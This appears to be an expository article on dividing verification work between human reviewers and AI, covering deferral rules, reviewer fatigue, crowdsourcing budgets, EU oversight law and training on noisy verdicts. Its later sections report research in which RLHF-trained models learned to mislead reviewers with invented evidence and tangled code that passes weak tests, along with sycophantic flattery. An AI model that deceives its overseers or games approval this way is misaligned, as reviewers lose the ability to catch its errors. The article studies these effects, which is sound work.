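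An organiser could assign items to a human or an AI by subject instead of by confidence. In the nine-source study, people were good at noticing social manipulation, while the AI was better at spotting suspicious links and code. Shi and colleagues wrote patterns like these into instructions for another model, GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and chose the judge. Compared with leaving everything to the AI, this improved accuracy by about five points on a set of questions about lying and reduced it by about seven on a set about cultures. It made no significant difference across the eight datasets overall. A pattern of strengths found in one collection of questions may therefore not hold in another.

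The results give a reason to keep people involved instead of adding a second AI. People's errors overlapped less with each model's errors than the two models' errors did with each other. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did, even though Gemini was more accurate than people overall. However, people who saw Sonnet's three most likely answers were right on only 20.6% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 36.7% for people who worked alone. The researchers did not establish that they had assigned people to these conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap.

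### Whether reviewers know when they are right

If the AI's confidence is a poor guide, an organiser might ask reviewers how sure they are, but earlier studies gave reasons to doubt that reviewers' confidence is reliable. For example, people who were bad at spotting AI-written articles felt almost as confident as those who were good at it.

*Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* measured confidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The crowdworkers' majority vote was right about half the time, and their stated confidence scored 0.253, no better than the 0.25 they would have scored by reporting 50% on every question.

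A statistical adjustment improved the score to 0.222, about 11% better than always reporting 50%. GPT-5-mini's adjusted confidence was about 19% better than always reporting its average accuracy. Reviewers' confidence is therefore somewhat informative once an organiser has corrected it against known answers, but less so than the AI's. Adding reviewers' confidence to the routing rule raised overall accuracy only from 69.2% to 69.3%, or about one question.

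Shi and colleagues instead looked at agreement among three reviewers, which had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. Assistance can also distort reviewers' confidence. People who worked through subtasks that Gemini prepared reported higher confidence, so the router chose their answers more often, but the combined result was no more accurate.

A reviewer usually has to judge an item before they can say how sure they are, and measuring agreement requires several people to judge it. These two signals can help an organiser decide whose verdict to use, but they don't save reviewers' time. To save time, the organiser must predict from the item itself whether a person will judge it correctly.

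Shi and colleagues trained a model to make this prediction on the nine-source study's questions. Its AUROC averaged 0.61 but was only 0.52 on the knowledge questions, which is close to guessing. The model made predictions about people in general, so the result doesn't rule out better predictions for a particular reviewer whose record the organiser knows.

That record must also be recent if the reviewer's accuracy changes. Mou and colleagues adapt the deferral rule by replacing *H*(*i*) with a value that depends on when the reviewer sees the item. Their system uses whether the reviewer's recent verdicts were right, which it can check only for items it has sent them. When the AI judges an item itself, the system reuses the reviewer's last known result. A reviewer who made a mistake just before a break may therefore still look unreliable after recovering, at least until the system sends them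 another item. An organiser could avoid this by sending every reviewer an occasional item even when the rule favours the AI.

### Choosing labels for a whole dataset

When reviewers compare two acceptable answers for training, there may be no correct verdict on which to base *H*(*i*). In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by predicting how useful human labels will be for a whole dataset. Their router, HyPER, assigns each comparison to a human or an AI for labeling.

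With 10,000 comparisons, there are 2^10,000 ways to divide the labeling between people and AI, far too many to try. HyPER uses a model to predict how well a reward model trained on a given mixture of labels would perform, then selects the mixture with the highest prediction. Miranda and colleagues trained the prediction model on MultiPref, the dataset in which reviewers had disagreed on 39% of pairs.

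On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the selected mixtures did 7% to 13% better than human labels alone or AI labels alone. In other tests, where the reward model picked the best of several answers, the improvement was 2% to 3%. Human labels helped most on requests that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. These results are more encouraging than those for routing single verdicts, but they show only that HyPER can find a mixture that trains a better reward model, not whether any particular human verdict was right. HyPER's choices also depend on the test used to compare mixtures, so a test that rewards the wrong qualities will lead it to choose the wrong labels.

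### Who judges questions of value

Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. If so, the deferral rule would always send questions about preferences to a person. A commenter on a post about the study by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues objected that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection. They added that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of people would decide, so the committee wouldn't need to meet.

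Bridgers and colleagues replied that an action can't match human values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions for judging. They said they didn't mean that any random group of people describes its values accurately. They also asked how anyone could check the AI's predictions of a committee without asking people. They would accept a smaller role for people if the predictions proved reliable, but would still want regular checks because values change.

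This reply supports asking people about values, but not sending every such question to whichever reviewer is free. A hurried crowdworker may be worse than an AI at predicting what the affected people would think after careful thought. The organiser could let the AI judge routine cases and regularly ask a well-chosen group of people to decide a random sample of them, with enough time to discuss each one. The sample has to include cases where the AI is confident, because a confidence threshold would never send those to people.

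## Assigning items to reviewers with limited hours

The deferral rule compares one reviewer with one AI on one item. Most teams have several reviewers, each with limited hours. If one person is the best judge of every item, assigning each item separately to the best reviewer will send that person the whole queue, so an organiser has to plan the assignments together.

### Who should get which items

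Suppose a team has ten medical items and ten code items to review, and two reviewers who each have time for ten items. The table shows how often each reviewer is right.

| | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 90% | 85% |
| Reviewer B | 85% | 55% |

If A takes the code and B takes the medicine, each averages 8.5 right and overall accuracy is 85%. Medicine is A's best subject, but giving A the medical items lowers overall accuracy to 72.5%, because A would get nine right while B would average only 5.5 on code. Assigning the items at random averages 78.75%.

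The best assignment depends on how much better A is than B at checking each kind of item. A leads by 30 points on code but only 5 on medicine, so A's time is better spent on code. Economists call this comparative advantage.

For a larger team, let *x*(*r*, *i*) be 1 if reviewer *r* judges item *i* and 0 if not. The organiser chooses the assignments that maximise

Σ *C*(*r*, *i*) × *x*(*r*, *i*)

where *C*(*r*, *i*) is the reviewer's verification capacity on the item. Each reviewer's items must fit into their hours, and each item goes to one person.

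We can solve small cases by subtracting a fixed penalty from the busiest reviewer's score on every item. With a penalty of 10 points, A scores 80 on a medical item, below B's 85, and 75 on a code item, above B's 55. Any penalty between 5 and 30 points gives the right assignment. Once A has the code, an eleventh slot from A would add only 0.05 correct verdicts on average, because A could only take over a medical item that B judges nearly as well. Paying the team's best reviewer for overtime would be a poor use of money.

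Maximising correct verdicts goes wrong when faults are rare, because it can favour a reviewer who approves everything. The organiser can minimise expected loss instead. If *p* is the chance that an item is faulty, *c* and *f* are the reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate, and the two kinds of error do harm *M* (false acceptance) and *N* (false alarm), the expected loss is

*p*(1 − *c*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*fN*

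In the earlier queue with 5% faulty items, if a false acceptance does 20 times the harm of a false alarm, the careful reviewer's expected loss per item is about 0.3 times the harm of a false alarm. For the reviewer who approves everything, it is 1.0 times that harm.

### What errors in the estimates cost

The organiser has to work from estimates of these accuracies. In the example with A and B, the organiser chooses correctly as long as A's estimated lead is larger on code than on medicine. The true leads differ by 25 points, so the estimates can be somewhat wrong without changing the choice. The table shows roughly what happens if the organiser estimates all four accuracies from test questions.

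| Test questions per reviewer and subject | Chance of choosing the worse assignment | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (toss a coin) | 50% | 78.75% |
| 5 | 23% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 15% | 83.1% |
| 30 | 4% | 84.5% |
| Perfect knowledge | 0% | 85% |

Five questions are enough to get more than half of the possible gain. But ten questions per reviewer and subject take up 40 slots, twice as many as the queue itself, so the estimates have to be reused for many later queues.

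Mistakes are more common when the leads are similar, but they reduce accuracy less. If the leads differed by only 5 points, relying on ten questions would lead to the worse assignment about 42% of the time, and each mistake would lower accuracy by 2.5 points.

The estimates also make the plan look better than it is, because the organiser tends to choose assignments whose estimates are too high by chance. When each estimate is based on ten questions, the chosen plan has an average estimated accuracy of about 86% but an average actual accuracy of about 83%. The organiser therefore has to test the plan on new items to find out how well it works.

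More test questions don't help if they don't represent the work. Raising every estimate by 5 points wouldn't change the assignment, but an error in just one estimate can. Suppose B's code questions were all easy, so B appears to be right 85% of the time instead of 55%. A would then seem to have no lead on code and a 5-point lead on medicine, and the organiser would confidently choose the worse assignment.

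### Fraud alerts for nine analysts

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that does this kind of planning. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software. DeCCaF needs only one reviewer's verdict per training item, whereas earlier methods for teams usually assumed that every reviewer had judged every item, which is impractical for most organisations.

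DeCCaF has three parts:

- A classifier estimates how likely an item is to be fraudulent.
- A second model takes an item and a reviewer's identity and predicts whether that reviewer will judge the item correctly. All the reviewers share this model, so it can learn from the whole team when it has little data on one person.
- A solver plans a whole batch of items at once, such as a day's work. The organiser enters each person's hours when the batch arrives, so absences don't require retraining.

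Alves and colleagues gave more weight in training to items where an error does more harm. In their main setting, they counted accepting one fraudulent application as equal in harm to rejecting about 17.5 legitimate ones.

The test of DeCCaF used synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, generated from anonymised real ones. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and the classifier shared the alerts. Each analyst had a history of about 2,900 verdicts on randomly assigned alerts. The table shows the average cost per 100 alerts, where one missed fraud counts as 1. The columns differ in how many legitimate applications the flagging model wrongly flagged.

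| Who judged the alerts | 5% wrongly flagged | 15% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (reject every application) | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Team, at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Team, using an earlier method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Team, using DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

DeCCaF's assignments had a 15% lower cost than random assignment in one column and a 9% lower cost in the other. The earlier method trains a separate model for each analyst and sends each alert to the highest-scoring person who still has time. Alves and colleagues attribute DeCCaF's advantage to its shared model, but assigning the whole batch together could also explain it, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

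DeCCaF clearly beat the earlier method in five of six scenarios with different costs and alert rates. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment. A missed fraud in that scenario was about 88 times as costly as a false alarm, and the predictions of which analysts would be right were worse than guessing. The predictions were just as poor in another scenario with the same costs, but DeCCaF still beat random assignment. Its advantage there probably came from choosing correctly when to rely on the classifier, which doesn't require estimating anyone's capacity.

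The researchers simulated the analysts with formulas in which each analyst's chance of error depended on the details of the application and the first model's score. This is more realistic than a fixed error rate, but they also made every analyst good enough to cost less, on average, than rejecting all the alerts, and real analysts may not meet that standard. The simulation can show that the planner works when errors follow a pattern it can learn, but it can't show that real analysts' errors follow such a pattern.

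Alves and colleagues also point out that assigning cases well can harm the best analysts. An analyst who gets the hardest cases will have a higher error rate and may look worse than a colleague who gets easy ones. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving everyone some randomly chosen items, which allows a fair comparison and provides new data for the model.

### Planning for tired reviewers

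DeCCaF treats a reviewer's accuracy as constant throughout the day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, present FALCON, a method in which each item sent to a reviewer can change how well they judge later ones. An easy item assigned early in the day may use up attention that the reviewer will need for a hard one later.

FALCON assumes that a reviewer warms up and then tires. If *n* is the number of items they have judged in the session, their accuracy is

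*w*(*n*) = *w*₀ + (*w*ₚ − *w*₀)(*n*/*a*)² up to item *a*, and

*w*(*n*) = *w*ₘ + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₘ) / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *b*))) after that

Here *w*₀ is the starting accuracy, *w*ₚ the peak and *w*ₘ the minimum. Accuracy peaks at item *a* and falls fastest at item *b*, and *k* sets how sudden the decline is. With one of the paper's settings, a reviewer in a 200-item session starts at 90%, reaches 100% at the tenth item, and falls to 85% by the 75th and 72% by the 100th.

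The system assigns each item to either the reviewer or the AI, based on the item and the reviewer's workload so far. It learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions, with a reward for each correct answer. The organiser sets limits on the reviewer's share of the work, such as 55% to 65%, and a penalty grows during training whenever the share falls outside them.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four older methods on four sets of images. Averaged over every possible division of work between the person and the AI, FALCON's accuracy was 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than that of the best older method. On one of the image sets, they also varied how fast the reviewer tired, without retraining the systems. FALCON's lead was 2.5 points for a reviewer whose accuracy stayed above 80% and 4.2 points for one whose accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50%.

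All the reviewers in these tests were simulated. One test, which the paper calls a real-world human study, took a published curve showing mammogram readers' recall falling from 78% to 66% over 100 readings and applied it to images of colon tissue. In the simulations, every item is also equally tiring and mistakes occur at random. Real readers may tire differently. Those in the screening studies described earlier mostly became more reluctant to flag a case, which an organiser might correct without reducing their workload.

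Mou and colleagues, whose EDA-L2D system tracks whether a reviewer's recent verdicts were right, came closer to testing real people. They simulated reviewers whose accuracy drifted in the same patterns as that of three crowdworkers labelling small photographs. EDA-L2D raised accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points over ordinary learning to defer. When they replaced the simulated answers with the workers' real ones, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the 0.8-point gain was not statistically significant.

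This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the researchers worked out each person's pattern from the same 200 answers they later replayed. The system therefore had advance information about roughly when each worker would falter. A manager would have to predict that from earlier sessions. Drift this large was also rare in the crowd.

Feedback on whether the reviewer's recent verdicts were correct added little. Without it, the system still gained 3.0, 2.1 and 0.9 points, because it had learned when accuracy usually fell. A simpler version with a separate rule for each position in the session did about as well. Feedback helped more when the reviewer departed from the usual pattern, but it added at most about 0.6 points, even when accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points.

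On chest X-rays, the system raised the score from 0.79 to 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mou and colleagues simulated these reviewers too, using a fatigue study of trainee radiologists, and exaggerated the drift to make differences between methods visible. They note that no clinician has tested the system and that an employer could misuse records of each person's accuracy to monitor staff.

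FALCON and EDA-L2D each divide work between one person and one AI. An organiser with a team would need to combine them with a planner like DeCCaF, and none of the three papers tests that combination. A simple rule, such as giving people the hardest items when they are usually at their best, may work nearly as well.

### When adapting the assignments saves money

An organiser can learn about reviewers while assigning them real work, instead of testing them first. *Bandit-Based Task Assignment for Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (Zhang, Ma and Sugiyama, 2018) proposes a method that first has every worker label a few tasks of each type. It then repeatedly picks the task with the least certain answer and draws a worker at random, favouring those with a better record on that type. Because the draw is random, workers who started badly can still be chosen.

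With ten workers, two types of task and ten trial tasks of each type, the method is guaranteed to make at most about 1,390 more errors over 10,000 labels than someone who knew from the start which worker was best for each type. Over a million labels the limit is about 13,600, or 1.4% of labels instead of 14%. However, the guarantee counts any disagreement with the workers' weighted vote as an error, so the method could learn to avoid the one specialist who recognises a fault, as the agreement-based models did in the cryptography example.

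Karger, Oh and Shah (2013), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, go further and question whether adapting the assignments helps at all. In their model, a worker who is right with probability *p* has a quality of (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 for someone who is always right and 0 for someone who guesses between two answers. The crowd's quality, *q*, is the average. To reduce the share of wrong labels to ε, an organiser needs a number of answers per item that grows in proportion to

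(1/*q*) × log(1/ε)

Karger and colleagues achieve this by assigning all items at random in advance, then giving more weight to workers who agree with the others. They prove that no adaptive scheme can improve on this rate of growth for every crowd of the same quality.

A simple case shows why there is a limit. Suppose 30% of workers are always right and the rest guess, so *q* is 0.3. If the organiser collects ten answers per item, about 2.8% of items (0.7¹⁰) will go only to guessers. The organiser can only toss a coin on those items, even knowing exactly who is guessing, so at least 1.4% of the labels will be wrong. Adaptive assignment could reduce this by sending some items to more people, but the organiser would still have to pay for the guessers' answers.

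The theorem allows adaptive schemes to reduce the required budget by a constant factor. For example, halving the budget at every level of reliability would be consistent with the theorem, and most managers would welcome that saving.

The proof also depends on conditions that don't hold in most firms. It assumes that all items are equally hard and that no worker is better at one kind than another. It also assumes that each worker arrives once, completes one batch and never returns, so finding an excellent worker doesn't help with the next batch. A hospital or software company can give the next item to a reviewer it already knows. Karger and colleagues say that adaptive assignment can help a great deal when workers are identifiable and reusable, and that getting the full benefit requires a reliable reputation system.

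The theorem covers the worst crowd of a given quality, and the paper gives an example where adapting does much better. If some workers are perfect and the rest guess, an organiser with 1,000 yes-or-no items can divide them into groups of about 32 and give each group to one worker after another until two agree on every answer. Two guessers would agree on a whole group about once in four billion tries. The method stops working when nobody is perfect. It would also fail with two reviewers who share the same gap in knowledge, since they could agree on every item and both be wrong.

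Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, drop the assumption that items are equally hard. Suppose a third of the items are answered correctly by every perfect worker, a third by only 75% of them, and a third by only 62.5%. If an easy item needs one unit of answers, a middle item needs four and a hard item needs 16 to reach the same reliability. An organiser who can't tell the groups apart in advance has to collect 16 units for every item, while one who can needs an average of seven.

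Their scheme gets close to that saving even when the difficulties aren't known beforehand. It collects a few answers on every item, settles the items it can label with confidence, and collects at least twice as many answers per item on the next group. In a simulation with this mix of items, it needed about 180 answers per item to reduce errors to 0.2%, compared with 360 when items were assigned randomly in advance.

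The workers in this model are still fleeting, so the saving comes entirely from giving hard items more people. The result doesn't show whether choosing better people helps. Khetan and Oh also define the right answer as the one most of the crowd would give, which excludes faults that mislead most competent reviewers. Collecting more answers about those faults would only make the organiser more confident in the wrong verdict.

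### Items that nobody available can verify

A planner that must assign every item will do so even when no reviewer is likely to judge it correctly. DeCCaF's constraints, for example, require each alert to go to exactly one analyst or the classifier. An organiser needs to set a minimum capacity to verify an item, so that the plan leaves the item unassigned if no reviewer meets it.

Splitting an item works if different people can each judge a part. The parts have to cover every way the whole could fail, and someone has to check how they fit together. Each part also adds a chance of error. If three people each judge their part correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three verdicts will be right only about 86% of the time.

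Assistance can raise a reviewer's capacity, but some kinds misled people in the fact-checking study, so the organiser should measure each reviewer's capacity while they are using the assistance.

Escalating means finding someone outside the usual team, at the price of money and delay. Withholding means not using the output at all.

This example compares these last two with an ordinary review. Suppose an output is worth $300 if it is sound and does $10,000 of damage if it is faulty, and 5% of such outputs are faulty. As in the cryptography example, a generalist catches a third of the faulty outputs and rejects no sound ones, while a specialist catches all the faulty outputs but also rejects 1% of the sound ones. The generalist costs $50 per item and the specialist $150.

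| Choice | Expected result per item |
|---|---|
| Release without review | −$215 |
| Generalist reviews | −$98 |
| Specialist reviews | +$132 |
| Withhold | $0 |

If the specialist is unavailable, the organiser should withhold the output. The generalist's review reduces the damage, but not enough to justify releasing it. If the record showed only that a person reviewed and approved the output, readers could not tell that the review was insufficient.

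*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents READY, a method for deciding whether a firm can put an AI agent to work. The firm sets a reliability target, and READY searches a set of human oversight rules for the cheapest one that meets it. If none does, the agent doesn't qualify. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data labelling and AI evaluation.

READY scores the final result after any human intervention, so it measures how often reviewers succeed and counts their mistakes against the oversight rule. This matters because sending more work to people improves results only up to a point. Suppose an agent is right on 95% of the half of its cases where it is most confident, and reviewers are right on 80% of the other half. Together they reach 87.5%. If the target is 90%, this rule fails, and sending reviewers more of the agent's confident cases could make the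 result worse.

The method chooses a rule using one set of cases, then tests it unchanged on new cases. This guards against overestimates like the one in the earlier example, where the chosen plan's predicted accuracy was 86% but its actual accuracy was 83%.

Chatrath and colleagues tried READY on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audit cases. One question was whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searched the patient's record and gave a verdict with its confidence, and the oversight rule determined which verdicts went to a clinician. Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%.

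The two agents were almost equally accurate, but one needed about a third more of the clinicians' time. The figures also suggest that the calculation didn't assume clinicians would catch every error. If they had corrected every error in a random 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases, accuracy would have reached about 83%, well above the target. Some of that difference may be a safety margin for the statistical test. Either way, the review burden depends on both the agent and its reviewers, so another hospital would need to measure it again with its own clinicians.

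### What EU law asks of the people assigned

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

Article 14 requires whoever builds the system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

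The Act, as published in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations should check the current text before relying on the original date.

Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires anyone to test individual reviewers. An employer could try to show competence with qualifications and training records alone, but a qualified person may still miss a particular system's errors. Results on test questions from that system would be more direct evidence. The rule on biometric matches has a similar weakness, because two competent people who have learned to trust the same misleading feature can separately confirm the same wrong match.

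## Training a model on verdicts from fallible reviewers

When developers train a model on reviewers' verdicts, a mistaken verdict can affect later outputs, including the ones that reviewers will judge next.

### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Suppose reviewers compare a correct answer with a wrong one 1,000 times and accidentally pick the wrong one 20% of the time. The correct answer still wins about 800 times, so a reward model trained on these verdicts will score it higher. The accidents mostly increase the number of comparisons the developer needs. Karger and colleagues measure a reviewer's quality as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the probability that the reviewer is right. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time scores 0.36, while a perfect reviewer scores 1, so the developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons as with perfect reviewers.

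Random mistakes don't cancel out completely, because a dataset may contain only a few comparisons of any one kind. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites error rates above 20% in many preference datasets. It also cites experiments in which noisy labels made the trained model worse.

If reviewers instead pick the wrong answer whenever it agrees with the user, more comparisons only strengthen the pattern. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions that link preference data to a tilted reward model and then to changes in the trained model's behaviour. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning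 from human feedback, and sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.)

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an updated version of GPT-4o that was excessively flattering. In one example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user said they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Reviewers' preferences are one possible cause of such behaviour, but the example doesn't show how much they contributed.

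### Why the catch rate falls when reviewers stay the same

In a hypothetical example, 50% of a model's outputs are correct, 40% are plainly wrong and 10% are persuasively wrong. Reviewers approve 90% of the correct outputs, 30% of the plainly wrong ones and 90% of the persuasively wrong ones. The developer keeps only the approved outputs, trains the model to reproduce their mixture, and repeats the process with the same reviewers.

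| Round | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasively wrong | Wrong outputs approved | All outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 42% | 66% |
| 2 | 68.2% | 18.2% | 13.6% | 56% | 79% |
| 3 | 77.6% | 6.9% | 15.5% | 72% | 86% |
| After many | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 90% | 90% |

The model improves, but by the third round reviewers catch only 28% of the wrong outputs, down from 58% at the start, because training has removed most of the errors they can recognise. An organiser who tested the reviewers on outputs from the first round would still measure a catch rate of 58%.

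The ratio stays at five correct outputs to each persuasively wrong one because reviewers approve both kinds equally often. If they approved 95% of the persuasively wrong outputs, the wrong outputs would outnumber the correct ones after 30 rounds. The example only filters outputs the model already produces, whereas reinforcement learning can lead a model to new ways of winning approval.

### An experiment with real reviewers

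Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training from human feedback makes a model's errors harder to catch. They used two small language models. One chose between two answers to each question about the QuALITY stories and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, a collection of coding exercises.

The reviewers were 35 freelancers, who had three minutes per answer, and ten engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The reference labels for answers came from people who had read the stories without a time limit, and those for programs came from an average of 34 tests each.

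For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Reviewers usually wrote only two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

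| | Reading, specialised reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in reviewers' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Reviewers' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. Random guessing between two options gives a 50% error rate, so reviewers checking the model trained with the specialised reward did worse than chance. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

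The reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's outputs as the original model's. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both models. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, with more variety. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

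After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, all of which its faulty programs could pass. In one example, the trained model's program misled reviewers even though it passed only 27% of the official tests, while the original model's program passed 58% but had an error that was easy to find.

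The programming result was partly due to the experiment's design, because Wen and colleagues deliberately rewarded passing easy tests. The reading result with the general reward is better evidence, since that reward came from ordinary preference data. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

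Reviewers had only three minutes to check an answer about a long story, so the experiment is better evidence about reviewers who are short of time than about those who lack ability. Wen and colleagues didn't compare stronger and weaker reviewers, so it remains unclear whether better matching of reviewers to outputs would have helped.

The models were also weak by 2026 standards, so these error rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. In a later parallel, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training from human feedback increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements. These results don't show whether reviewers became worse at spotting errors.

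### Giving each reviewer a reliability score

A developer can try to correct for reviewers' mistakes by including their reliability in the learning algorithm. The usual method is the Boltzmann choice formula. If *R*(*i*) and *R*(*j*) are the true values of two answers, a reviewer with rationality β prefers *i* with probability

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = e^(β*R*(*i*)) / (e^(β*R*(*i*)) + e^(β*R*(*j*)))

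A reviewer with a β of 0 guesses. As β rises, the reviewer picks the better answer more often, especially when the difference in value is large. The formula is equivalent to σ(β × (*R*(*i*) − *R*(*j*))), which has the same form as the GLAD model described earlier, with β as the reviewer's ability and the difference in value as the item's easiness.

Many systems assume the same β for every reviewer. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) give each reviewer their own β in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* and ask which reviewer a learning algorithm should consult. Sometimes it should consult a less reliable one. The table shows how often each of three reviewers would pick answer A over answer B, depending on how much better A is.

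| Reviewer's β | A is better by 1 | A is better by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The reviewer with a β of 10 is the best person to ask which answer is better, but they almost always pick A, so their choices don't show how much better it is. In 100 comparisons like this, the reviewer with a β of 1 would pick A about 73 times if the difference were 1 and about 95 times if it were 3. How often this reviewer is wrong therefore indicates how large the difference is.

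For each comparison, Barnett and colleagues' algorithm predicts how much each reviewer's answer would improve its estimates, then asks the most useful reviewer. They tested it by simulating 21 reviewers who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. Over 100 questions, the algorithm learned the reviewers' preferences better than choosing reviewers at random or always asking the most reliable one. It consulted reliable reviewers early to learn which features people liked, then less reliable ones to learn how much people liked them.

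This is little help when a reviewer only has to decide whether code is faulty, because there is no size to estimate. The method also assumes that mistakes become rarer as the difference grows. If a careless reviewer were wrong on 27% of all comparisons, the method would estimate every difference as 1. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they treated each person's β as known and constant, and didn't model systematic bias.

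### Expertise that depends on the question

In *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022), β depends on both the reviewer and the question. Four simulated reviewers, each with a different specialty, compared recordings of two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a robot walk. When the algorithm picked a reviewer at random for each question, the trained systems averaged 396 on balancing and 259 on walking. When it always picked the most expert reviewer for each question, they scored 756 and 890.

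The walking result is convincing, but scores on the balancing task varied so much across the five training runs that the gain could be due to chance. The algorithm also knew each reviewer's true expertise. Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out that this would be impossible with real people, and their early attempts suggested that estimating expertise would be difficult. The result therefore shows the value of perfect estimates.

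Daniels-Koch and Freedman compared the best reviewer with a random one, who often knew little about the question. They didn't try deliberately choosing a somewhat less reliable reviewer, so their result doesn't contradict Barnett and colleagues.

Some questions fell outside everyone's specialty because they compared recordings that different people understood best. Choosing pairs of similar recordings reduced this problem but lowered the balancing score from 756 to 580, possibly because the system learned less from similar pairs. Also favouring pairs whose value was uncertain raised the score to 794. An organiser may therefore need to choose the comparison and the reviewer together.

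### Weighing reliability against cost

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds the cost of each reviewer's time. At every step, its algorithm either acts on its current estimates or pays to ask a particular reviewer. It plans several steps ahead to decide whether the answer would be worth the cost. Unlike the planners described earlier, it doesn't account for reviewers' limited working hours.

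In one simulation, the algorithm recommends conferences to a student. One conference has 80% applied papers and 20% theory papers, and another has 20% applied papers and 80% benchmark papers. If applied papers have a relevance score of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1, the conferences average 6.6 and 5.6. If applied papers score only 6, the averages are 5.0 and 5.2, so the second conference becomes the better choice. The paper types rank the same in both cases, so the algorithm has to learn how large the differences between the scores are.

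The algorithm could spend a day asking one of three professors to compare two types of paper. Over 1,000 simulated days, it earned more reward than methods that asked questions only during the first 50, 100 or 200 days. It also did much better when it could choose the professor than when it was assigned one at random. But the first comparison favours the algorithm, because the other methods could consult only a professor with a β of 0.01, who was right barely more than half the time.

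In another simulation, the "reviewers" were COVID-19 tests, ranging from a $1.20 symptom survey to a $62 laboratory test. The algorithm identified the most effective vaccine with few tests. Handing out vaccines at random without testing scored slightly higher during the trial but did not show which vaccine worked best. Paying for reliable information may therefore be worthwhile only if the organiser can use it later.

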